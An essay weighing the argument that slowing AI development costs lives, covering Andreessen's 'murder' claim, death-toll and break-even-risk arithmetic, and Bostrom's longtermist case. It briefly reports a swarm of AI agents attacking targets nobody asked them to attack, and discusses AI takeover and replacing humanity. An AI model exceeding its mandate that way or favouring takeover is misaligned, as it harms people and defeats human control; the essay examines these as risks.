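# Does slowing AI development cost lives and welfare? The cost-of-delay argument

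## The argument, and whether causing delay amounts to killing

The cost-of-delay argument is an objection to slowing AI development. Its proponents expect advanced AI to bring cures, faster economic growth and longer lives, and they point out that people who die before those benefits arrive never receive them. The objection matters more now that slowing down has support inside the industry. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that several leading AI executives supported a slowdown, while other technology leaders objected to the idea (Huamani 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*).

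In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI would prevent many deaths that nobody can prevent today.
2. Slowing its development makes those benefits arrive later.
3. In the interval people die whom an earlier arrival would have saved.
4. So whoever slows AI down bears responsibility for their deaths.

Cancer shows why the argument is appealing. A cure that comes in five years instead of fifteen can save people who would otherwise have died of the disease in the ten years between. The lives and welfare lost to a later arrival are the cost of delay, and estimating them takes medicine, economics and forecasting. Whether anyone is to blame for those losses is a separate question, and the list connects the two only with the word "so".

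Better versions of present systems would be enough to deliver some of the hoped-for benefits. Proponents usually expect the most dramatic ones, such as an end to ageing, to come from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the stage just before superintelligence, without drawing a sharp line between the two. People who want to slow this development often cite existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The numbered argument omits that risk and depends on the unstated assumption that AI which arrives early will also be safe.

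A delay is any later arrival of advanced AI, whatever the cause. A slowdown lowers the pace of development, and a pause stops some part of it for a time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks for a slowdown and says he does not mean a halt to training models or to technical progress. It also matters who slows development. A company can hold back its own work, several companies can agree on limits, or a government can impose limits on all of them.

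How bad extinction would be compared with delay depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter for how they affect people who exist, and creating additional people has no value in itself. Extinction is terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive. On an impersonal view, the lives of all the people who might exist in the future count too, so extinction also prevents whatever good those lives would have held. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed delay against extinction mainly from the impersonal view in 2003 and from the person-affecting view in 2026.

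### Andreessen's two texts

The harshest version of the argument comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI companies. He made his case in two 2023 texts that serve rather different purposes.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, Andreessen (2023) argues that AI will give every child a patient tutor and every scientist and doctor an assistant, produce new medicines, and eventually cure all diseases. He also expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders with AI advisers will make fewer mistakes. He calls developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation". Much of the essay attacks the case for restriction. Andreessen borrows two labels from the history of Prohibition to sort the supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from rules that keep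 competitors out. He then takes up five feared harms and rejects four of them, granting only that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that AI is code that people own and control and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

Andreessen does not accuse those who slow AI of "murder" in that essay. Its section on the danger of failing to pursue AI at full speed is about China, and the danger he fears there is the loss of American and Western dominance.

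In October, Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long series of short declarations, most of them beginning "We believe". Under the heading "Intelligence", he declares that medicine is in the stone age compared with what humans and machines could achieve together, and that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire. He then claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

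He gives no argument for the word and does not weigh the deaths AI might cause against those it might prevent. The manifesto lists "existential risk" as one of the names under which a "demoralization campaign" has worked against technology. The accusation therefore depends on his claim in June that AI cannot turn on people. If that is true, slowing AI for fear that it will do so has no benefit, and no lives saved offset the deaths that AI could have prevented in the meantime.

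That support has weakened. A system can do damage without being alive, and Amodei cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident is hard to reconcile with the comparison of AI to a toaster. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

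The press objected to the manifesto at once. Fortune (2023) doubted that anybody wanted to slow down medical or scientific AI, and brought up the people AI might kill. The second objection is central to the dispute. The first is weaker than it looks, because when a company improves its general-purpose models more slowly, the biologists who use them also get help more slowly. 404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a strawman, under a headline that described him as condemning "regulation". His own word, "deceleration", is broader. While some regulations don't slow AI development at all, a chip shortage can slow it a great deal without any regulation.

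### The precedent in drug approval

An older form of the complaint concerns the regulation of medicines. A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that turns out to kill people, or by holding back for years a drug that would have saved them. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration, prominently the economist Milton Friedman, have long argued that officials have reason to fear the first mistake far more than the second. When a dangerous drug kills people, the victims can be identified, their families know what happened, and investigators can trace the cause. When a patient dies of heart failure while a good drug is under review, only heart failure appears on the death certificate, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. The critics conclude that officials lean towards caution because they are held responsible only for the visible deaths, and that more people die in total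 than if the agency gave both kinds of death equal weight.

Deaths from a delay in AI would be at least as hard to see, because nobody could identify the cure that would have come or the people it would have reached. But a drug under review already exists, and trials give some idea of how many patients it would help, whereas the cures expected from advanced AI are forecasts. The harms from acting too soon also differ. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, and the harm falls mostly on those who took it. With superintelligence, people fear a mistake that nobody could reverse and that would harm everyone, including those who never used it.

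The drug argument also works without an accusation of murder. Its point is that officials should count deaths they have a motive to overlook, and a supporter of slower AI can fully agree with that.

### Killing, letting die and blocking a rescue

Murder is a kind of killing, so people who slow AI down are murderers only if they kill. On the usual distinction, a person kills by starting the process that ends in a death, as a poisoner does, and lets someone die by failing to interrupt a process already under way, as someone does who walks past a drowning man. Cancer and old age were under way long before anyone proposed slowing AI, so by this test anyone who failed to speed up a cure let patients die but did not kill them.

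Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction between killing and letting die matters. In 1975, James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. That seems right, but both men want the child dead, and the second would have lost only the inheritance by saving him. Those two features explain much of why he seems as bad as the first man, and neither applies to supporters of slower AI.

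Andreessen's defenders have a stronger reply. Suppose a swimmer has set out towards the drowning man and somebody on the shore grabs her and holds her back. The water still kills the man, but the person who holds her back has done something much closer to killing than the walker who passes by, because he stopped a rescue that was under way. So it matters who slows AI, and how. A company that takes more time over its own models declines to help, or helps later, whereas a government that forbids every company to go faster stops others from helping. An agreement among companies does some of both, since each company holds itself back and helps to bind the rest.

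The same dispute arose in a public discussion of Bostrom's second paper in 2026. A defender of acceleration argued that anyone who blocks a cancer cure until a patient dies of the cancer has harmed that patient, and that calling the harm a "foregone benefit" does not change the outcome for him. A critic answered that people sue the factory that released a carcinogen, but not the scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure or the agency that turned down her grant. The defender replied that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and that a government does the same when it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine. The critic disagreed that force made the difference. A surgeon who freely walks out in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, the critic argued, while someone who forces a scientist to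 retire early harms her but not the people her discoveries might have helped.

These cases differ mostly in whether the patient has a claim to the help. The surgeon has taken on the patient, who is now lying cut open on the table because of it. Sick people have no such claim to research that a scientist has yet to do, except perhaps where public money has already paid for it. In this respect, a pause in AI development resembles the forced retirement.

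The retirement example is too mild, however, because it involves only one scientist, whose effect on medicine nobody could have predicted. If a government forced every cancer researcher in the country to retire, knowing that a cure was close, most people would say it had wronged the patients as well as the researchers, even though no patient had a contract with any of them. The scale and predictability of the loss matter, and believers in the cost-of-delay argument claim that the loss from slowing AI would be both large and predictable.

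Both examples fit AI worst in giving no reason for the interference. Suppose the gunman has grounds to think that the surgeon's instruments carry an infection that could kill everyone on the ward, including the patient. If he is right, he has saved lives. If he is wrong, the patient has died because of his mistake, and an inquiry would ask how good his grounds were and whether a quicker check would have settled the matter. It might find him reckless, but it would hardly find that he set out to kill. People who want to slow AI because they fear a catastrophe are in roughly his position, and how we should judge them depends on how large the danger is and whether slowing AI reduces it. The defender of acceleration granted in the same exchange that much of the case for speed rests on the risk being low.

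The disagreement over the examples was also about the burden of proof. The critic objected to calling the effect of a pause "grave harm" because people generally demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms than for one that fails to prevent a harm. The wording therefore makes a pause harder to defend before anyone has estimated its effects. The defender replied that the deaths are worth preventing whether or not a court would hold anybody liable. Both points can be true. Bostrom prefers the word "cost", which includes the deaths without implying that anyone is to blame.

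### Intent, foresight and unknown victims

Murder also normally requires an intention to kill, or a disregard for life nearly as bad. Most advocates of slowing AI want fewer people to die, though they foresee that some will die waiting. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, accepts that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits.

Foreseeing that a decision will lead to deaths does not make it murder. A government that builds a motorway knows that people will die on it, and a health service that pays for one treatment knows that patients who needed another will go without. If foresight were enough, setting any public budget would be murder. But anyone who foresees deaths has a duty to have a good enough reason for the decision, and to look for a less harmful way of getting the same result.

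Amodei offers a useful test of the reason for a delay, which is what developers would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Now that researchers have better models to study, he believes an extra year or two spent on that work could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. The test also counts against careless slowdowns. If nobody made AI safer during a pause, lives would be lost for nothing, and the people responsible could not defend it for long by citing good intentions.

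Nobody can identify the people who would die because of a month's slowdown, but that alone doesn't excuse it, since a man who poisons a reservoir murders people he has never met. The poisoner, however, can be fairly sure that his act will kill. A legislator who votes for a safety test cannot know whether the AI would have produced the cure, whether the cure would have reached a given patient in time, or whether the test delayed anything at all while other developers carried on. Each doubt lowers the number of deaths the legislator should expect from the vote, but not to zero, and a small chance of delaying a very large benefit can still be a serious expected loss.

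Taken literally, Andreessen's sentence also applies to too many people. "Any deceleration" covers the engineer who takes a year off and the investor who backs a games studio instead of an AI laboratory. The charge can even apply to Andreessen himself. If it is murder to cause deaths that are foreseeable only statistically, then someone who speeds AI up, and by doing so raises the chance of a catastrophe, is open to the same charge. Andreessen can escape it only by showing that the risk is negligible, and his case would then depend on that evidence rather than on calling delay murder.

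People can die because of a delay even if nobody killed them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Nobody killed him by working too slowly, but he might have lived if the research had finished a few years earlier. If the forecasts of AI-made cures are right, a slowdown would leave other families in the same position, including families of people who had good reasons to vote for it.

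## How many lives a delay would cost

The number of lives lost to a slowdown can be estimated by multiplying three numbers: how many people die each year, what share of those deaths advanced AI would prevent, and how many years the policy would actually delay that prevention. Only the number of deaths is known with any precision, and it's the one proponents like to quote.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give almost the same total, 63 million for 2025. A one-year delay would cost at most 62 million lives, and would cost that many only if AI would prevent every death, including murders and car crashes, and the policy postponed all of that benefit for the full year. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths and the policy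 postponed this by six months, the delay would cost 3.1 million lives.

The daily figure is also misleading about who a delay would harm. The victims would be people who fall ill around the time the cures would have come, not people dying today, whom AI that hasn't been built cannot help. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of deaths in 2035, two tenths in 2036, and so on until it prevented all of them from 2044. If everything came a year later, an extra tenth of each year's deaths would occur in each of those ten years. That adds up to one full year of deaths, the same total as if the cures had all arrived at once, but spread over ten years.

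Matthew Barnett, who argues publicly for accelerating AI, has written that a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved. At today's rate, deaths over ten years would total 620 million, and counting them all already assumes that AI would prevent every death. A total near a billion would require almost 100 million deaths a year. Yearly deaths are rising as the world's population ages, and Ritchie and Mathieu expect them to keep rising until they match births, which now stand at 132 million a year. But the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts that point, when world population peaks, in the mid-2080s. Barnett's total would therefore suit a technology due around the middle of the century or later, but it is roughly 50 percent too high for one that might arrive in the next ten years.

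### Break-even risk, counted in lives

A delay saves lives if it makes extinction less likely. The break-even risk is the reduction in extinction risk at which a delay saves as many lives as it costs:

break-even risk = (deaths per year × share prevented × years of delay) ÷ population

With 8.2 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. To save as many lives as it loses, a year's delay must cut the risk by about 0.76 points if AI would prevent every death, or by 0.076 points if it would prevent a tenth. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If a 10% risk remains after the delay, the threshold falls by a tenth.

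Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The one-year delay would save 820 million expected lives and lose at most 62 million, so it would save more than it lost however many deaths AI could prevent. His rejection of the ten-year delay depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. That delay would save 82 million expected lives and lose up to 620 million, but if AI would prevent less than about 13% of deaths, the loss would be below 82 million and the delay would save more lives than it lost.

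Each year of waiting adds ten points of safety in one case and only a tenth of a point in the other, so many supporters of a slowdown could agree with Barnett about both. They disagree with him about what a delay would achieve. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that waiting would hardly change the odds. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, but that method depends on someone surviving to make the fixes.

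### What a count of lives leaves out

Counting lives treats a death at 90 and a death at 9 as equal losses. Extinction would kill people of every age, who Bostrom estimates have about 40 years left on average. Most people who died because of a delay would be old, and a 90-year-old whom AI saves from cancer may die of heart failure two years later. So if AI brings ordinary cures, counting lives overstates the harm of delay.

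The distortion largely disappears if AI leads to a treatment that ends ageing. Bostrom calculates that people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live about another 1,400 years on average, so an old woman who died just before the treatment arrived would lose about as many years of life as a young one. Counting lives also ignores illness that doesn't kill. A cure for arthritis would save very few lives but would spare many people years of pain.

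Income is missing from the count as well. Suppose advanced AI raised economic growth from 2% to 5% a year. A year's delay would replace one year of 5% growth with one of 2%. Since 1.02 divided by 1.05 is about 0.97, income in every later year would be about 3% lower than without the delay, and people would reach each level of income about seven months later. After a ten-year delay, income would be about 25% lower.

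The gap lasts only as long as growth continues at 5%. If the boom ended at some natural limit, a delayed economy would eventually catch up. Adding the lost income to the lost lives would also double-count some of the harm, because growth prevents deaths partly by paying for food, clean water and hospitals.

### The share of deaths AI would prevent

High estimates of this share rely on forecasts such as Amodei's. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes that the central idea of Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. In September 2026, Amodei still expected that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

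One drug shows how tight that schedule is. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that it had begun a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with the help of AI. Phase 3 is the large, late test that regulators normally want before approving a drug. Insilico calls this the first such trial for a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, or about 2030.

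For drugs to cure most major diseases by 2031, they would have to be at a similar stage now, unless trials become much faster. Amodei thinks they can. He argued in the 2024 essay that trials are slow largely because many new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect a small benefit. A drug that clearly cured people would need fewer patients and less time. That is reasonable, but researchers would still have to follow patients for five years to find side effects that take that long to appear.

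Long trials don't necessarily reduce the harm from slowing AI development. If every drug needs four years of testing, a drug that AI discovers a year late also reaches patients a year late. But if AI proposes more drugs than hospitals can test or factories can make, a year without new proposals would hardly affect patients, because there would still be a backlog to work through. The number of lives lost to a slowdown therefore depends partly on how soon AI proposes drugs faster than they can be tested and made.

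There is also evidence from patients for AI that helps doctors with diagnosis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, which is the usual practice. In the other, radiologists read the scans with AI support. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could have been due to chance.

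This is a real benefit, and earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, which matters in countries with too few radiologists. But these results don't show how many lives were saved. An earlier diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment or makes it work better, and some cancers that screening finds would never have killed the patient.

A treatment prevents only the deaths of people who receive it. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the mid-20th century, but it still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries. Cheap, capable AI might help by doing some of the work of the doctors those countries lack. But anyone who puts the share of preventable deaths near 100% is also assuming that the world will distribute AI's medicines far better than it distributes existing ones.

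### Would a pause stop medical AI?

Supporters of a slowdown reply that it need not affect most of this. Rentosertib and the Swedish screening software came from specialised tools, and a limit on the most powerful general models would let such work continue. Even strict proposals allow it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt to progress towards superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would keep existing AI in use and allow new specialised systems that are safe. They admit that it would still forgo some beneficial capabilities.

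Barnett expects specialised tools such as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to do much less for human health than general-purpose digital agents that could replace human workers in many kinds of job. He argues that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale. For the same reason, he doubts that better medical AI alone could reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease. General agents could speed up all the other industries too, but he thinks the breadth that makes them so useful also makes them dangerous.

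He is probably right that a pause that exempted only medical tools would lose something important. But the MRI example also suggests that the facilities and trained staff needed to put a discovery to use take a long time to build up, and much of that work can go ahead during a pause. Governments can open trial sites, train nurses and expand drug factories with the AI they already have.

The estimate should therefore count only the deaths that new general AI would prevent and that specialised tools and existing models would not, which is a smaller share than proponents tend to use. If general AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, and the tools that a pause allowed would prevent a fifth, each year of the pause would lead to nearly 19 million extra deaths, or 30% of the yearly total. Nobody has good evidence for either share, but anyone who quotes the full 62 million yearly deaths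 is assuming that medicine would not advance without the next generation of AI.

### How long the delay would be

Proposals for slowing AI involve delays of very different lengths. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for legal speed limits on AI development. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

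Under this rule, biologists could use the new model during the wait if its developer released it to them. Patients would lose out later, because the following model would arrive later. A single 90-day delay would lead to the loss of at most 15 million lives, but each big advance would bring another wait. Häggström, who thinks Amodei's plans are far too timid, adds up the delays from the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own. He estimates that if we are six more generations of models away from AI that nobody can stop, the waits would delay it by 84 days in total.

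The same calculation with waits of 60 to 90 days gives a total delay of a year to a year and a half. That is close to the extra "year or two" in which Amodei thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger. If AI would prevent every death, a delay of that length could lead to 61 to 92 million more deaths, and it would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 to 1.1 percentage points to break even. The actual delay would be shorter, since engineers would keep improving AI with older models while they waited.

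| Real postponement | Deaths if AI would prevent all | Break-even risk if all | Break-even risk if a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 points | 0.003 points |
| 90 days | 15 million | 0.19 points | 0.019 points |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.76 points | 0.076 points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 points | 0.76 points |
| 30 years | 1.9 billion | 23 points | 2.3 points |

The table holds yearly deaths and population at their present level, so it understates the deaths from the longest delays.

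When only one company delays, the delay may cause almost no additional deaths. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But if a competitor releases an equally good model in the meantime, patients get their cures as soon as they would have without the delay. The delay also improves the world's safety less, unless the competitor takes similar care.

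Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a ten-year American pause might postpone the cures by only about half a year.

Many who want a slowdown have in mind something far milder than a ten-year pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a signatory of the 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* who describes a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today.

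Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a far longer delay. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty would have "unlimited duration", with a review conference every three years. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The treaty's executive council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote, and the draft names medical technology as a possible one. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

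Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose an agreement to halt development, potentially for decades. They grant that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but fear it would not be enough because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. They would lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years and agreed on methods that work. They say even a 10% chance of extinction should justify the agreement.

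A count of lives does not fully support them on that last point. Removing a 10% risk would save 820 million expected lives. If AI would prevent every death, a delay of about thirteen years would lose that many lives, and if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, it would take about 130 years. So someone who expects AI to end disease and ageing needs either a much higher estimate of the danger, which Yudkowsky and Soares have, or a reason to count more people than those now alive to justify a halt of several decades.

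## Future generations: why Bostrom put safety before speed

The estimates so far count only people alive now. Counting people who might exist later makes the loss from delay far larger, but it gives a far stronger reason to accept delay for safety. Bostrom derived both results from the same few numbers in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He wrote about advanced technology in general, but both sides of the AI dispute still argue about his conclusion.

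### The lives lost each second

Bostrom begins with the starlight that goes to waste in empty space. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people living good lives. To estimate how many, he assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 stars. With very advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might get 10^42 computing operations per second from each star. A human brain performs at most about 10^17 per second, so computers around one star could run 10^25 simulated minds, and those around all the stars in the supercluster could run 10^38.

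If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means losing 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans. If 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the loss is still over 10^13 potential lives per second, compared with about two actual deaths per second worldwide.

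Taken alone, this seems to favor maximum speed. For a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any ordinary charity. Even the deaths that worry Andreessen would be a tiny part of the loss from delay.

### Why the argument turns round

Bostrom then considers the chance that humanity never settles space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose that a civilisation would last a billion years and produce the same amount of value in each of them. A delay of one year loses a billionth of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total, on average. The two are equal when:

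break-even delay = reduction in risk × length of the future

One hundredth of a billion years is 10 million years, and Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last longer than a billion years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. In the count of present lives, the same delay had to lower the risk by up to 7.6 percentage points.

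The number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because a larger population increases the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. The comparison depends on how long the future lasts. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, shows that the value of surviving grows with the length of the future, while the value of arriving a year earlier doesn't. Even if humanity lasted only a million years, as a typical species does, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved our chances of survival by about one in a million.

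Bostrom's result depends on four assumptions:

- **Value adds up across people.** A thousand times as many happy lives must be about a thousand times as good. Bostrom thinks it is enough if this holds for a significant part of what matters.
- **Later lives count as much as earlier ones.** He allows for some discounting of the future, but it would have to be very slight. At 1% a year, the whole future is worth only a hundred years at full value, and one point of risk justifies a delay of just one year. Ord defends a rate of zero. Economists discount money partly because people who receive it later will be richer, which is no reason to discount their well-being.
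- **The future is good on balance.** If most future lives were miserable, extinction would prevent more suffering than happiness.
- **Delay lowers the risk.** Bostrom's maxim is "Minimize existential risk!", which supports a slowdown only if slowing down makes a catastrophe less likely. If a pause gave the lead to less careful developers, the same arithmetic would count just as heavily against it.

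The cost of delay also depends on what ends humanity. If we last until the stars burn out, delaying progress leaves us less time to enjoy its benefits. But in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord considers an end we cause ourselves, such as an invention that inevitably kills everyone. If all progress came a year later, so would that invention. Humanity would have an extra year at today's quality of life and lose nothing afterwards. Ord compares speeding up in this situation to skipping a good early track on an album, which gets you to the better songs sooner but means you hear one fewer song.

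He concludes only that supporters of progress need a view on how humanity will end, not that progress is bad. In his model, all kinds of progress also speed up or slow down together. But if AI development slowed, other work could continue, including work on safety and on the institutions that might control AI.

### The exception for people alive now

The paper reaches a different conclusion on the person-affecting view. Bostrom explains that this view leaves out nearly everyone in the far future because almost anything we do now changes who meets whom and which children they have. A different policy therefore creates different people rather than making the same people better or worse off.

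In one of the two cases Bostrom considers, nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, so extinction would take from each living person only the rest of an ordinary lifespan. He puts this loss in the same range as world poverty and disease, so preventing extinction is very important but doesn't override everything else.

In the second case, some people alive today live long enough, perhaps because medicine learns to reverse ageing. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. Those people might live for billions of subjective years, with much greater mental powers. They would lose all that if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh these risks against each other, and speed regains much of its importance. Bostrom calculated the balance in his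 2026 models, but not in 2003.

### If AI replaced humanity

Barnett accepts the reversal for a threat such as a giant asteroid, which would leave nobody to settle space, but denies that it applies to AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread across the cosmos. He agrees that the deaths of eight billion people would be an absolute disaster, but argues that the far future would not be empty. He had gone further in 2025, arguing that the usual case for delay depends on favouring our own species. He wrote that someone who gives equal weight to every mind has no reason in principle to prefer a human future to an AI one.

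Barnett's objection applies to only part of existential risk. Bostrom's definition covers both the extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent loss of its potential. A surviving AI civilisation would avoid extinction, but whether it would also avoid a permanent loss of potential depends on how good it would be.

A future with only AI systems might contain no good at all if they aren't conscious, because nobody's life could go well. Barnett replies that consciousness doesn't require biology, and that several mainstream theories imply that suitable computers could be conscious. Defenders of Bostrom should be careful with this objection, because his figure of 10^29 also assumes that computers can support conscious minds.

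Conscious AI might still care about little that we value. Barnett replied in 2025 that every human generation dies and is replaced by another with somewhat different values, and that AI trained on human writing would also inherit something from us. But the comparison with generations is weak, because children share their parents' biology and much of their culture. An AI that killed everyone would have shown that it lacked one of the most important human values, which is some reason to expect less from the civilisation it built.

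Not every AI catastrophe would leave an AI successor to humanity. In the discussion of Barnett's post, Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI could survive without us. If the weapon killed everyone, the AI would stop running once the power stations failed.

David Denkenberger made a more mathematical objection in the same discussion. A takeover would avoid an astronomical loss only if the AI future were almost exactly as good as the human one. If it were 99% as good, the billion-year calculation would still justify a delay of 100,000 years to cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point. Barnett replied that humans will probably lose control eventually, so preventing a takeover now only extends human control for a while. Denkenberger answered that this argument holds only if the eventual loss is certain. If there were a 1% chance that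 humans keep control for good, and the AI future were 99% as good as ours, the same cut in risk would still justify a delay of 1,000 years.

These figures show that the stakes are large, but not whether a future controlled by humans or by AI would be better. If the AI future were 1% better, the same calculation would favour letting AI take over. Barnett thinks we have too little evidence to say which is better, so he would decide by the effects on people alive now. His position seems too neutral about a violent takeover. It is more reasonable for a peaceful handover, where there is no evidence yet that the AI successors are hostile.

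### Whether anyone can predict so far ahead

Barnett's other objection is that nobody can forecast the effects of a policy over billions of years. Housing experts have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do over twenty or thirty years. He thinks supporters of delay would have to show that delay changes the far future permanently and predictably, and doesn't merely postpone a world run by AI.

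Extinction is unusual because it is permanent, so a forecaster has to judge only whether it might happen in the coming decades and whether a policy would make it less likely. Those questions are hard, but they don't require a forecast of the next billion years. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, imagined someone five million years ago who learned that humans would evolve. That person could not have predicted in detail what would happen to chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

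Guthmann also objected that Barnett can't claim ignorance of AI's harms while treating its benefits as assured. In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, expects predictions to go out of date faster as economic growth speeds up, so that tenfold growth might shorten the predictable future from decades to years. That would make the cures harder to forecast as well.

The reply from permanence is weaker when an AI civilisation replaces humanity. We can be sure that an extinct species will stay extinct, but it is much harder to know whether a few years of extra safety work would still influence that civilisation's values a million years later.

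Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, tests the general objection with a model in which later events can wipe out the benefits of preventing extinction now. He compares spending a million dollars on public health, which would provide 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years, with spending it on reducing extinction risk. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing extinction risk does more good as long as the later risk of extinction stays below about 1.3% a century. But on some plausible views about the world, this advantage depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

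Grilo puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. On Bostrom's arithmetic, removing even that risk would justify a delay of a hundred years. Someone could accept this strange result, but it is also a fair reason to doubt that we should act on the arithmetic alone.

### How long the future would last

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a shorter future weakens Bostrom's conclusion, because Bostrom's formula multiplies the reduction in risk by the length of the future. People who worry about existential risk often put it near 20% for this century. If it stayed at 20% in every later century, the whole future would be worth about four times as much as one century, and removing all of this century's risk would be worth at most one century. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth five years of civilisation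 instead of 10 million.

To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to bring the risk below about seven in a hundred million per century. Thorstad examines several reasons to expect such a steep fall, including growing wisdom and greater spending on safety as societies get richer, and finds them too weak. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on when the fall comes. In his model, if the risk is 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of civilisation, but only a tenth of a century if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries.

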